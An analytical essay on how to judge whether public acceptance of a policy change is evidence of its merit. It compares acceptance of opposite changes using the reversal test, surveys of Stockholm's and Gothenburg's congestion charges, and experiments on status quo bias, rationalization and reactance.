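A critic can honestly choose smoking rooms as the opposite of the smoking ban, and a defender can honestly choose compulsory smoking, because they may have different claims in mind. Smoking rooms are the right comparison for the claim that the ban was better than smoking rooms. Compulsory smoking is more useful for testing whether the ban improved on the old rules, because people would show by refusing it that they don't accept just anything.

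Sending non-smokers outside would cause much the same inconvenience as the real ban, since one group has to stand in the cold under either rule. People might refuse it on the merits, because they think smokers should bear the cost of their own smoke, or they might refuse it only because non-smokers outnumber smokers. To tell these reasons apart, we would have to ask the two groups separately. If most smokers also refused the exchanged rule, that would be much better evidence for the ban than refusal by a large majority made up of non-smokers.

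### Whose acceptance counts

A single acceptance rate can hide large differences between the people a change frees or enslaves and everyone else. Suppose one country abolishes slavery, freeing one person in five, and another country that has no slavery introduces it, enslaving one person in five. After abolition, all the freed people accept the change, and so do 55% of everyone else. After the introduction of slavery, none of the enslaved people accept it, but 80% of everyone else do. Acceptance is then 64% in both countries (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 in the first and 0.8 × 0.8 in the second), and an observer who looked only at the totals would report two-way acceptance.

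A survey that left out freed and enslaved people would be even worse. It might show, to use invented numbers, 55% acceptance of abolition and 80% acceptance of slavery. Any survey or election that excludes the people a change harms can be misleading in the same way.

The test therefore has to include everyone whom either change affects, even people who would be victims only under the change that nobody made. Researchers should also report results separately for groups whose interests conflict. Here the enslaved refuse one change and the freed accept the other, so the people with most at stake accept only one of the two. Researchers can also ask whether people would still accept a change if the winners and losers traded places. If a slave owner accepts slavery but would refuse to be a slave, his acceptance depends on which side he is on.

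Enforcement needs particular care because slave owners can punish complaints. An enslaved person's silence may therefore come from resignation or fear. An observer who counted silence as acceptance would find more acceptance where owners enforced slavery more brutally.

### The reversal tests

Bostrom and Ord use opposite changes for a different purpose, which is to detect status quo bias in people who *oppose* a proposal. Their main example is a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence. Many people think that its overall consequences would be bad. The reversal test has three steps:

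1. Ask these opponents whether lowering intelligence would have good consequences overall.
2. If they think that would be bad too, ask them why we can't do better by changing the level of intelligence in one direction or the other.
3. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the idea of a local optimum, a value from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum.

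Opponents of a change can sometimes explain why the current state would happen to be the best one. For example, evolution has probably kept the human heart at about the right size for the body. They can also argue that the change itself would cost too much, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, or that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Or they can reply that we have no duty to create people with better lives, only to benefit those who will exist anyway. Bostrom and Ord think none of these replies succeeds as an objection to raising intelligence. Some opponents don't face the challenge because they would welcome the opposite change. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who objects to parents choosing their children's genes, seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they do now.

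The double reversal test uses a thought experiment to take such replies into account. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply, and it will lower everyone's intelligence for as long as it stays there. A gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by the same amount, and it seems clear that people should take it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they have ever been. If they should not damage their brains to prevent this, Bostrom and Ord conclude, there is a strong case for using the therapy even without the poison. Anyone who would let intelligence rise at the end of the story has already weighed the risks and the difficulty of adjusting to the higher level.

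In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Steve Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord's description of the burden of proof needs clarifying. He also thinks that they missed one way of meeting it and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed. Their own wording supports the first complaint. They ask opponents to explain why changing the parameter can't improve our position, but they also let opponents reply that another value might be better but isn't worth the transition costs. An opponent could therefore give a reply they allow without giving the explanation they ask for.

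The reversal test is for opposition to a proposed change, while the symmetry test is for approval of a completed one. In the reversal test, people consider two opposite changes that nobody has made, and it is suspicious if they reject both. In the symmetry test, people have already lived with one change and accepted it, and it is suspicious if they would also have accepted the opposite change had they lived with that instead.

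Status quo bias can produce both opposition before a change and approval after it, because a completed change becomes the status quo. The same people could reject both a higher and a lower speed limit in advance, then come to like whichever one the council imposed. So detecting bias in their earlier opposition would not be a reason to trust their later approval. The reversal test also needs a quantity that can move both ways from its present value, so it doesn't fit Sweden's choice in 1955, when the only alternative to driving on the left was driving on the right.

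The end of the double reversal story resembles the repeal comparison, since both concern whether people would undo a change they already have. People might keep any change they had got used to, which we can check by running the story the other way. Suppose a mineral in the water is about to make everyone more intelligent. Few people would take a treatment to cancel the gain, and those who did would surely want to reverse the treatment when the mineral ran out. This version doesn't support lowering intelligence, so habit alone doesn't explain the original result.

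### Fixing the opposite in advance

Anyone who already knows how people reacted to a change can usually find an opposite that gives the answer they want. To prevent this, a researcher can settle the comparison in writing before looking at any data on acceptance:

1. Write down the claim that acceptance is supposed to support. "Better than the rival plan" calls for the rival plan as B. "Better than before" calls for a plainly bad B whose faults would be about as easy to notice as A's.
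2. Describe A without praising or criticizing it: which rule or quantity changed, from what to what, who gained and who lost.
3. Construct B from that description, using a scale that matters to the people affected. If two scales give different opposites, keep both and compare A with each in turn.
4. Record the size, cost, visibility, enforcement, time elapsed, publicity and promoter of A, and specify the same for B, except where a difference is part of what makes one change better.
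5. Decide whose acceptance to count, whether to measure compliance or endorsement, and how long after the change to measure it.
6. State which results would count as one-way and two-way acceptance, and commit to reporting the result for every opposite on the list.

A health ministry that claimed the smoking ban improved on the old rules might choose compulsory smoking as the opposite change, B. It might plan to ask smokers and non-smokers separately, five years later, whether the change was right. Pub owners who doubted the ministry's good faith could add smoking rooms to the list, but only before anyone had seen the results.

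If a historical change is famous, everyone involved may already know how the public responded. In that case, the researcher can give the description from step 2 to people who don't know which country it comes from and ask them to construct the opposite.

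## Why opinion rises after a change takes effect

Suppose support for the town's 20 limit rose from 40% just before the change to 60% two years after it. We can't observe how support for a 40 limit would have changed, but we can ask what caused the 20-point rise and whether each cause would also have raised support for the 40 limit.

### Seven causes

Support may have risen because residents learned what the limit does. Parents saw fewer near misses outside the school, and drivers found out how much longer their journeys took. Residents would have learned different things from a 40 limit, so learning would have raised support for it only if it had also turned out better than they expected.

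People also learn when their fears about a change prove wrong. Shopkeepers may have predicted that the 20 limit would keep customers away, and then the customers kept coming. But people often exaggerate how disruptive a change will be, and they might have exaggerated the dangers of a 40 limit as well. Their relief is good evidence that the 20 limit is tolerable and much weaker evidence that it is better than 40.

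Status quo bias and rationalization would have favoured a 40 limit just as much, once it was in place. A driver who has to live with a 20 limit persuades himself that he enjoys the calmer journey, but he would have persuaded himself that he valued the time saved if the limit had been 40.

Residents may also change their view of what other people think. If the council passes a limit and nobody protests, they may conclude that most of their neighbours approve, and start to approve too. They would have drawn the same conclusion if the limit had been 40 and nobody had protested. But support that spreads between neighbours can also reflect real learning. If ten parents notice that the road is safer and persuade a hundred neighbours, the neighbours' support depends partly on the road being safer, but an observer shouldn't count it as if each of the hundred had noticed the improvement independently.

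People also make decisions that depend on a change. Under the 20 limit, a family might buy a house on a main road that used to be too noisy. Under a 40 limit, someone might have taken a job further away. Either would lose something if the council reversed its decision. Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave the inner city in 2006. Until the end of 2008, it exempted cars that run on alternative fuels. *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a paper on the first five years, found that the exemption substantially increased sales of these cars. While the exemption lasted, their buyers had a reason to want the charge to stay.

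Support can also rise without anyone changing their mind, because opponents die or move away. Suppose a town lowers its speed limit and one resident in ten leaves within two years. If 30% of those who leave supported the lower limit, compared with 70% of those who replace them, support rises by four percentage points. If the town had raised the limit to 40 instead, different people would have left, and people who like driving fast would have moved in.

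### Subtracting the causes that work both ways

If we could divide the rise by cause, we could estimate what would have happened under the 40 limit. The figures in this table are invented, on the assumption that a 40 limit would have led to more accidents than people expected.

| Cause | Rise under the 20 limit | Rise under a 40 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the real effects | 4 | −5 |
| Corrected fears | 3 | 3 |
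| Status quo bias | 6 | 6 |
| Rationalization | 2 | 2 |
| Views of what others think | 2 | 2 |
| Attachment | 1 | 1 |
| Opponents leaving or dying | 2 | 2 |
| Total (percentage points) | 20 | 11 |

Support would have risen under either limit, so a critic who said that people come to accept anything would be nearly right. But the two rises differ by nine points, and this difference is the evidence because all of it comes from learning. The other causes would have added 16 points to support for the 20 limit even if residents had learned nothing. A rise of only ten points would therefore have been a bad sign, because it would have meant that experience was turning people against the limit while habit raised support.

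These causes are harder to separate in practice. Maria Börjesson, a transport economist who has studied Sweden's congestion charges, told KTH, the Stockholm university where she worked, that there is a "feedback loop" between liking a charge and believing it works. Someone who has rationalized a charge may therefore tell a pollster that it has cut traffic, and we would wrongly attribute the change of mind to learning.

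### Stockholm's change of mind

Congestion charges are a useful case because researchers have tried to separate the causes of the rise in support. Stockholm charged drivers one or two euros, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a line around the inner city on a weekday. The charge began as a trial in January 2006. The city stopped it that summer, held a referendum in September and brought it back permanently in 2007.

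Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges.

| Survey | Respondents | Situation | Would vote yes, leaving out "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,600 | No charge | 43% |
| 2005 | 1,600 | Trial about to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | 1,600 | Trial under way | 53% |
| December 2007 | 3,040 | Permanent charge | 65% |
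| 2010 | 2,946 | Permanent charge | 67% |
| 2011 | 1,837 | Permanent charge | 68% |

Two-thirds of those with an opinion opposed the charge just before it began, and six years later more than two-thirds supported it. The first three surveys covered the whole county, the next two only the city, and the last one the county's urban core, but Eliasson compared the areas and found that the change in coverage made little difference.

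People's support for the charge rose much more than their belief in its benefits, which counts against the popular explanation that drivers came to support it because they saw it work. The charge did cut traffic across the line by about 22% and congestion by 30 to 50%. But belief in the benefits rose a little when the trial began and then stayed level until late 2007, while support climbed another 12 points. By 2010 and 2011, belief had dropped back to roughly its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support more than tripled from its lowest point even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion. Among the drivers who paid most often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

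Eliasson also calculated what support would have been if only beliefs and self-interest had changed. He sorted people into 12 groups by what they had at stake and how much they thought the charge would help, then held support within each group at its 2004 level and let only the group sizes change from survey to survey. He found that changes in beliefs and self-interest explain only a minor part of the rise in support. If people had come to support the charge because they had learned that it worked, many would have moved into the groups that believed in it, and the calculated support would have risen along with actual support.

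This calculation could miss some learning because it measures only beliefs about congestion. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2009) also concludes that a better grasp of the concrete effects was not the main cause, but suggests that experience taught people what the charge meant for their own well-being. A driver who dreaded paying two euros and then hardly noticed it has learned something, even if her beliefs about traffic haven't changed. Eliasson accepts that fears of crowded trains and technical failures didn't come true and that this may have helped, but he doubts that it can explain such a large rise in every group, including people with no car.

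Asking people why they changed their minds would not settle this, because many don't know that they did. In 2006, 29% of respondents said that they would vote yes and had become more positive that year. In the 2007 survey, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. Drivers also underestimated how much their behaviour had changed. Their answers implied that they had cut their trips across the line by 5 to 10%, but private trips had fallen by about 30%.

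Eliasson thinks the best explanation is that the meaning of the charge changed. People first argued about it as a broken election promise, and later about whether driving was immoral. Once the trial started, the share of newspaper articles that were positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42%. After the referendum, the parties that had opposed the charge took power, brought it back and earmarked the money for a motorway bypass. Soon every party supported it. A victory at the polls and favorable press coverage would have helped almost any policy, so they could have raised support for the opposite policy too. The bypass is different because it changed what people were being asked to support, and some of the 68% who supported the charge in 2011 may have liked the road more than the charge.

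Eliasson had earlier co-written *The Stockholm congestion charges*, which concluded that the strong support was based on real and perceived effects on traffic, together with environmental and political attitudes. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because beliefs can explain who supports a charge at a given time without explaining why total support rose. In the latest surveys, support was about 90% among people who thought the charge brought large benefits, far higher than among those who saw none. If the charge had failed, fewer people would have believed in large benefits, and support would probably have settled at a lower level. The level of support in Stockholm may therefore have depended on the charge working, even though little of the rise came from learning about traffic, and dividing the rise by cause doesn't capture that dependence.

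### Measured, or left over?

Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in January 2013. Researchers sent out a postal survey in November 2012 and another a year later, asking how people would vote on "the congestion charges and the related infrastructure package". They received 1,582 replies to the first and 1,426 to the second. Among respondents who had an opinion, support rose from 33% to 50%. The surveys went to separate random samples, so they can't show which individuals changed their minds. But people moving in and out of the city can't explain much of a 17-point rise in one year. Even if 5% of residents had been opponents who left and were replaced by supporters, support would have risen by only five points.

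Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, used these surveys to separate several possible causes: benefits and costs that differed from what people expected, how the city would spend the money, a change in what kind of policy people thought the charge was, and changes in their attitudes to the environment, equality, taxes and pricing. They concluded that status quo bias was the dominant cause and that some of the others contributed a little. None of the rise came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

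That last result matters most for the symmetry test, because it attributes none of the rise to pleasant surprises. The finding about status quo bias is less secure. Status quo bias wasn't among the causes the researchers set out to separate, which suggests that it is their name for whatever those causes didn't explain.

It is easier to see how this happens in a related model. Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, combined the Gothenburg data with surveys from Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon. Their model gives each respondent a score for how favourable they are to the charge, based on how often they would pay it and on four underlying attitudes:

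- concern for the environment
- approval of taxation
- concern for equality
- approval of using prices to ration scarce things

Four cut-off points then divide the scores into the five possible answers, from "certainly no" to "certainly yes".

In all four cities, people who cared about the environment or approved of taxes were more likely to vote yes, and people who expected to pay the charge often were more likely to vote no. When Hess and Börjesson forced every estimate for Gothenburg to be the same before and after the charge began, the model fitted badly (a test statistic of 242.8, where anything above 82.5 is too high). They then let some effects of gender and car ownership differ between the two years, along with the cut-offs that turn a person's score into an answer. With the remaining estimates kept the same, the model now passed the test (62.6, with a limit of 72.2). Attitudes influenced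 the vote much as before, but the cut-offs had moved, so a person with the same score gave a more favourable answer in 2013 than in 2012. Hess and Börjesson call this "status quo acceptance".

But the cut-offs would also have moved if everyone had been relieved that the charge caused no chaos, had noticed that their neighbours no longer complained, or had seen that the traffic was lighter. The model includes no measure of these. It shows that support rose by about the same amount among people with different attitudes, which is consistent with status quo bias but also with other causes.

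A comparison between cities has the same weakness. For *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* (2014), Hamilton, Eliasson and colleagues surveyed 1,837 people in Stockholm, 1,178 in Helsinki and 1,500 in Lyon. Support was 68% in Stockholm, which had a charge, and 36% and 32% in Helsinki and Lyon, which didn't. After they allowed for car ownership, tolls and attitudes, the odds of a more favourable answer were still only about a third as high in Helsinki as in Stockholm, and a quarter as high in Lyon. They attribute this remaining gap to experience, but again it is only the part that their other variables didn't explain. They also asked people in Stockholm about abolishing a charge and people elsewhere about introducing one, so a general reluctance to change anything would have widened the gap.

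A more direct check is to compare Stockholm residents' support for the charge they already had with their support for extending it. In 2013 more than 70% supported the existing charge, but only 47% wanted to extend it to the Essinge bypass, a motorway that drivers could still use for free, according to Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the bypass was the last free route between the north and south of the city. The extension took effect in January 2016, and support for charging the bypass reached 53% that year, as Börjesson (2017) reports in *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges*. Status quo bias predicts such a rise, but it closed only about a quarter of the 2013 gap between support for the existing charge and support for the extension.

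If people favour whatever is in force, support should have fallen when Stockholm paused its charge. In April 2006 support across the county was 53%, and Eliasson found that it usually ran three points higher in the city, which suggests about 56% there. In the September referendum, some weeks after the charge stopped, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. A drop that small could easily be due to sampling error or to who turned out to vote. A few weeks may also be too short for people to get used to free roads again. The charge stayed off for about a year, but Eliasson's series has no survey from the rest of that time.

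### The first few days

Learning takes time, so a rise within days of a change probably has another cause. The psychologist Kristin Laurin used this idea in three field studies, published as *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018).

In the first, she recruited people in San Francisco through Facebook advertisements and asked them about a ban on selling plastic water bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more positive about it than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The two groups were made up of different people, so they may not have been alike to begin with.

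The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, where a new law was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked them how much of their smoking they did in those places, and later asked them again about the same period. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the law took effect gave much the same figures as before, while those who answered just after it gave lower ones. The Association for Psychological Science suggests in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that the second group may have adjusted their accounts of the past to make the ban seem less of a loss. Learning more about the law in those few days could not have changed how much they used to smoke on patios.

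In the third study, Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in December 2016, again in the week before Donald Trump's inauguration, and once more in the three days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, participants were nearly twice as likely to report more positive attitudes after the inauguration as before it. Even people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony tended to become more favourable. The shift also appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. This comparison is meant to rule out learning as the cause, but it relies on people knowing what changed their minds, which the people of Stockholm were poor at.

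Laurin's explanation is that people make the best of a situation once it feels real and they feel stuck with it. If she is right, opinion should rise whatever the change is, including after the opposite one. Her studies don't test this, because she observed each place only under the outcome that happened. Experiments that randomly assign people to opposite outcomes can test it.

The size of the effect also seems to vary with the issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's decision in Roe v. Wade, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less. The same article, written before New York began its congestion charge, predicted that drivers there would view it at least slightly more favourably "regardless of how it impacts their commute in practice". Any part of a rise that happens regardless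 of a change's effects is equally likely whether those effects are good or bad, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### When people resist instead

People sometimes make the best of a restriction, but sometimes they value a freedom more because someone is threatening to take it away, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

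In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits (a standardized effect of 0.26), and students told it was only likely were less favourable (−0.18, just short of statistical significance). These effects were larger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40) and did not appear among infrequent drivers.

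Perhaps the students had taken the law's certainty as a sign that everyone agreed with it. To check, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone while driving, telling half that the ban was in the United States and half that it was in India. Both groups got the same information about how likely officials were to approve the ban, so they had the same clues about its popularity. When the ban was certain, those who read about the American ban said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than it did to those who read about the Indian one. When the ban was only likely, they said it mattered more. So changed views of what others think can't explain the difference. However, both experiments measured only what people felt minutes after reading about a law, and the first had about 25 people in each group.

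Given these results, when we choose an opposite change, B, to compare with A, we should imagine B as equally certain. If A is already law and B is only a proposal, people may rationalize A and resist B. They will then seem willing to accept only A, when they would also accept B if it were law.

Reactance also affects which survey should serve as the baseline. Support in Stockholm fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% as the trial approached. If part of that fall was reactance, an opposite policy might have gone through the same dip and recovery. Support later rose by 34 points from its lowest level but only 25 from 2004, so a defender of the charge who quotes the larger figure may be counting the end of the resistance as a success of the policy. Gothenburg's first survey also took place shortly before the charge began, when support was near its lowest.

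But certainty doesn't explain all of the timing in Stockholm. In April 2006 the charge was a temporary trial, and voters would soon be able to end it. Laurin and colleagues count a restriction like that as uncertain, so by their account people should have resisted it, but support rose by 19 points. Belief in the benefits rose at the same time, so learning and corrected fears are more plausible causes of this first rise than of the next one. By December 2007 the charge was permanent and support had risen another 12 points, while beliefs about its effects hadn't changed. Rationalization fits that second rise better, though the deal to fund the motorway bypass came in the same period.

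### Charges that people went on opposing

Lyon's experience shows that two-way causes are not strong enough to make people accept every charge. Hamilton and colleagues describe how the city opened a new stretch of ring road with a toll in 1997 and rearranged the parallel roads to push drivers onto it. People boycotted the road, demonstrated at its barriers every week and occasionally destroyed them. The authorities eventually took the road over from the private company that ran it and cut the toll drastically. Stockholm's acceptance is therefore at least some evidence that its charge was easier to live with than Lyon's toll.

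Support for Gothenburg's congestion charge didn't last either. In a referendum in September 2014, 55% voted to abolish it, although a poll soon afterwards put support at 51%. Politicians kept the charge and raised the peak rate by 22% the following January, to bring in more money rather than to reduce congestion. By March 2016 support was falling.

People in both cities had time to get used to their charges, so status quo bias alone doesn't explain why opinion held up in Stockholm and slipped in Gothenburg. Traffic across the line fell by about 20% in Stockholm and 12% in Gothenburg, where journey times improved in a smaller part of the road network. Gothenburg also spent much of the money on a rail tunnel whose estimated benefits were less than half its cost. Opinion was more favourable where the charge did more good, as we would expect if people were responding to its merits. But Gothenburg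 depends more on cars, and its politicians had presented the charge as a way to raise revenue, which could also explain the difference.

Most of Gothenburg's 17-point rise in support would probably have followed a worse charge too, so it does little to show that the city was right to introduce one. The difference between the two cities is more informative, because habit and rationalization affected opinion in both and should partly cancel out. But it can only help to show that Stockholm's charge was better than Gothenburg's, and the traffic counts are better evidence of that than the polls.

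## Experiments that assign opposite outcomes at random

Stockholm and Gothenburg differed in their politics and their dependence on cars as well as in their charges, so a gap in opinion between them has several possible explanations. Random assignment removes most of these. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and toss a coin for each one to decide whether that person gets change A or the opposite change, B. The result doesn't depend on age, politics or temperament, so the two groups will be much alike on average. If one group then accepts its change far more readily than the other, the change is almost certainly the reason.

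Holland's problem remains for individuals, since nobody lives under both changes. But each group shows roughly what the other would have done, and the estimate for the symmetry test is a subtraction:

acceptance of A among people given A − acceptance of B among people given B

If 60% of the people assigned A accept it and 58% of those assigned B accept it, the estimated difference is two points, and a critic can say that the people in the study would have accepted either change at about the same rate. This result doesn't show that the same individuals would accept both, because those who accept A could be largely different kinds of people from those who accept B. It also doesn't show that A and B are equally good, or that people would notice the faults of each equally well.

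Psychologists who study status quo bias usually report how much support an option gains from being in force. They subtract the share of people who favour A when B is in force from the share who favour A when A is in force. Their data often also contain both figures needed for the symmetry test.

### Budgets, jobs and bids

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, most of them in their first year of a business degree, a questionnaire of imaginary decisions. In the neutral version of a question, all the options were new. In other versions, one option was already in place, and students could keep it or change it. No student saw two versions of the same question. These are some of the results for questions with two options.

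| Decision | Chose A when both were new | Kept A when it was in place | Kept B when it was in place | Estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget: 70% for cars and 30% for roads (A), or the reverse (B) | 53% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| College job: East Coast (A) or West Coast (B) | 74% | 80% | 79% | 1 |
| Shares: moderate-risk company (A) or high-risk company (B) | 60% | 63% | 56% | 7 |
| Car colour: silver (A) or red (B) | 70% | 67% | 38% | 29 |
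| Bid: $115,000 (A) or $125,000 (B) | 86% | 95% | 28% | 67 |

Students were equally willing to keep a budget and its mirror image, as a critic would predict. But nearly all students who started with the lower bid kept it, while most who started with the higher bid abandoned it.

The results for the jobs are more surprising. When both offers were new, students preferred the East Coast college by almost three to one. Yet those who imagined already working at the West Coast college were just as likely to stay as those on the East Coast. A researcher who saw only the 80% and the 79% would conclude that students didn't care which coast they worked on. Including a third group, for whom neither option is already in place, can reveal a preference that the other two groups don't show.

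However, only 20 students started in the East Coast job and 38 in the West Coast one, so the estimate of one point has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The margin for the budgets is about 27 points. To measure the budget difference to within five points, the researchers would have needed more than 700 students in each group. Showing that two changes are equally acceptable takes a much larger experiment than showing a gap as wide as the one between the bids.

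Samuelson and Zeckhauser also combined the results of all their questions into a simple rule. If a proportion *n* of people choose an option when everything is new, about 0.17 + 0.83*n* keep it when it is already in place. We can apply this to both options and subtract:

(0.17 + 0.83*n*<sub>A</sub>) − (0.17 + 0.83*n*<sub>B</sub>) = 0.83(*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub>)

The 0.17 is the advantage of being in place, and because A and B both receive it, it cancels out, leaving 83% of the original gap in preference. Researchers usually cite this study for the strength of status quo bias, but its rule implies that the bias removes only a small part of the difference in acceptance. By that rule, two options would be equally acceptable only if people had no preference between them to begin with. The jobs are an exception, since the rule predicts a gap of 40 points and the students showed a gap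 of one.

In another question, students played a water commissioner dividing water between a town and its farmers during a drought, and read how much the previous commissioner had given the town. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The precedent clearly influenced them, but they rarely repeated an extreme one. Only 21% kept an allocation of 100,000 and only 6% kept one of 300,000, compared with 48% who kept one of 200,000. However, the students could choose any amount, and people who can't change a policy may put up with one they would never choose.

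Researchers can use prices to estimate the value of a change separately from the preference for staying put. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked 58 students to imagine running a firm in an old building and to say how much more rent they would pay to move to a newer one in a better location. Another 75 imagined that the firm was already in the newer building and said how large a rent cut would persuade them to move to the old one. The first group valued the better premises at 10% of the newer building's rent and the second at 22%. The midpoint, 16%, is an estimate of what the newer building is worth to them, and the preference for staying put accounts for about six percentage points on either side. Both groups preferred the newer building, so the preference for staying put affected only how strongly they preferred it.

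Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with Americans recruited online, assigning the versions at random. The first sample of 311 people answered two of the questions, and a second sample of 316 answered all four. The researchers again found status quo bias for the budgets, investments and jobs, but little sign of it for car colours. They also estimated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. Each question offered four options, so the results confirm the general pattern but not the exact figures for pairs in the table.

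They suggest that the result for colours was different because changing colour is easier and less uncertain. A buyer can ask a dealer for another colour at no cost and know what they will get. Someone who leaves a college may have to move house and make new friends, and can't be sure of liking the new job. If that is why students stayed on both coasts, their acceptance was two-way without being irrational. It would still be a poor guide to which job was better, because the difficulty of moving would keep people in either.

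### Presidents and tuition fees

The third field study in *Inaugurating Rationalization* could track opinion only about the candidate who became president. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) compared responses to either winner by varying the result people expected. In the week before the November 2000 American election, they approached 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, which the researchers attributed to a group of expert analysts. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

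Republicans rated both Bush and Gore higher the more likely each seemed to win. Democrats did too, although their trend for Bush was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). People with no party showed no clear trend for either candidate, perhaps because the result mattered less to them.

This supports Laurin's view that people make the best of whatever is coming, but the effect was small compared with that of party loyalty. The published test statistics imply that, setting aside the effects of other factors, party explained about 42% of the variation in ratings of Bush and the forecast only about 4%. Partisans became a little more willing to accept the other side's candidate, but were still far from accepting both candidates equally.

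People can also infer from a forecast of victory which candidate is more popular, so they may have been adopting the majority's view. Kay and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on a decision that no public vote would settle. They told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years at 20%, 50% or 80%. Depending on the version, the change was a rise or a cut, and either small or very large. Students rated its desirability from 1 to 15.

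Students found large rises less unwelcome, and large cuts more welcome, when told they were more likely. The stated chance made no difference to ratings of small changes. There was no sign that students rationalized one outcome more strongly than the other, but they still preferred cuts to rises by a wide margin at every level of likelihood. A critic who shows that people rationalize both A and B has therefore explained why people accept each more than they otherwise would, but still has to show that they would accept both equally.

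Rises and cuts of the same size, from the same trustees and with the same stated odds, are about as well matched as opposite changes can be, but they weren't equally believable. Another 183 students, given the same statements by Kay and colleagues, thought the rises much more likely than the cuts (6.2 against 3.6 on a nine-point scale). If the cuts had been as believable as the rises, students might have rated them even higher, widening the gap.

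### The same street, planned or already built

*Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (Andersson, Timmons and colleagues, 2025) used a policy much closer to the congestion charges. In four experiments with 800, 400, 1,521 and 3,017 people, the researchers described a town whose main street had one lane for cars, separate cycle lanes and wide pavements. They told some participants, chosen at random, that this layout already existed and told the others that it was a plan. Everyone rated the layout itself from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like).

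In the first experiment, the existing layout scored 5.5 on average and the planned one 4.7. Almost a quarter of people rated the planned layout below the midpoint, compared with fewer than a tenth for the existing one. The same pattern appeared in all four experiments, and when the researchers combined three of them, the difference in ratings was about half a standard deviation. This difference was larger than the one between drivers and non-drivers, and it was roughly the same within each group.

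The share of people who disliked the layout was therefore about 15 points lower when it existed, close to the 17-point rise in support for Gothenburg's charge. The two measures are too different to compare strictly. But nobody in the experiment had learned anything from using the street, so a shift of that size can occur without experience of a policy's benefits.

Andersson and colleagues examined whether the order of people's thoughts was the cause. In the third experiment, people listed whatever came to mind about the layout and marked each thought as positive, negative or neither. When the layout existed, 79% listed only positive thoughts, put the positive ones first or showed no clear order, compared with 56% when it was a plan. In the first experiment, people who read about a plan were also keener to know how it would affect local businesses (70% against 55%). The researchers argue that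 people considering a plan begin by asking what could go wrong, and that their first answers influence their judgement.

That explanation isn't specific to cycle lanes, so it should also apply to a street designed for cars. But the experiments included no such street, so they measure only how much being in place helps A. The full test would need four groups, with a layout that favours walking and one that favours driving, each either planned or built. If building each layout raised its rating by 0.8 points, the two increases would cancel out in the estimate, and any remaining gap would come from the layouts.

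The description of the plan also said that car parking spaces outside shops would become bicycle parking, whereas the description of the existing street mentioned the bicycle parking but not the lost car spaces. Some of the 0.8 points may therefore come from the reminder of a loss rather than from whether the street existed. Residents of a real town would know what their street used to look like, at least for the first few years.

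Presenting the plan as a way to restore the walking and cycling that traffic had driven out had a small effect of its own, raising ratings by about a tenth of a standard deviation across the experiments. An opposite change should therefore come with a comparable history. If A's supporters describe it as a return to how the town used to be, comparing it with a B described as a break with the past would be unfair.

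### One politician on both sides

*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) tested whether people would follow the same politician towards opposite policies. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy, so Barber and Pope could use his actual statements to tell some Americans that he took the liberal side and others that he took the conservative side. They then compared people's own positions. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservative were the most likely to follow him in either direction.

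Those followers' approval of a policy is largely evidence about who proposed it. An observer who saw only the conservative version might have concluded that they supported the policy because they were conservatives, but responses to the liberal version show that many of them would have supported a liberal policy if Trump had proposed it.

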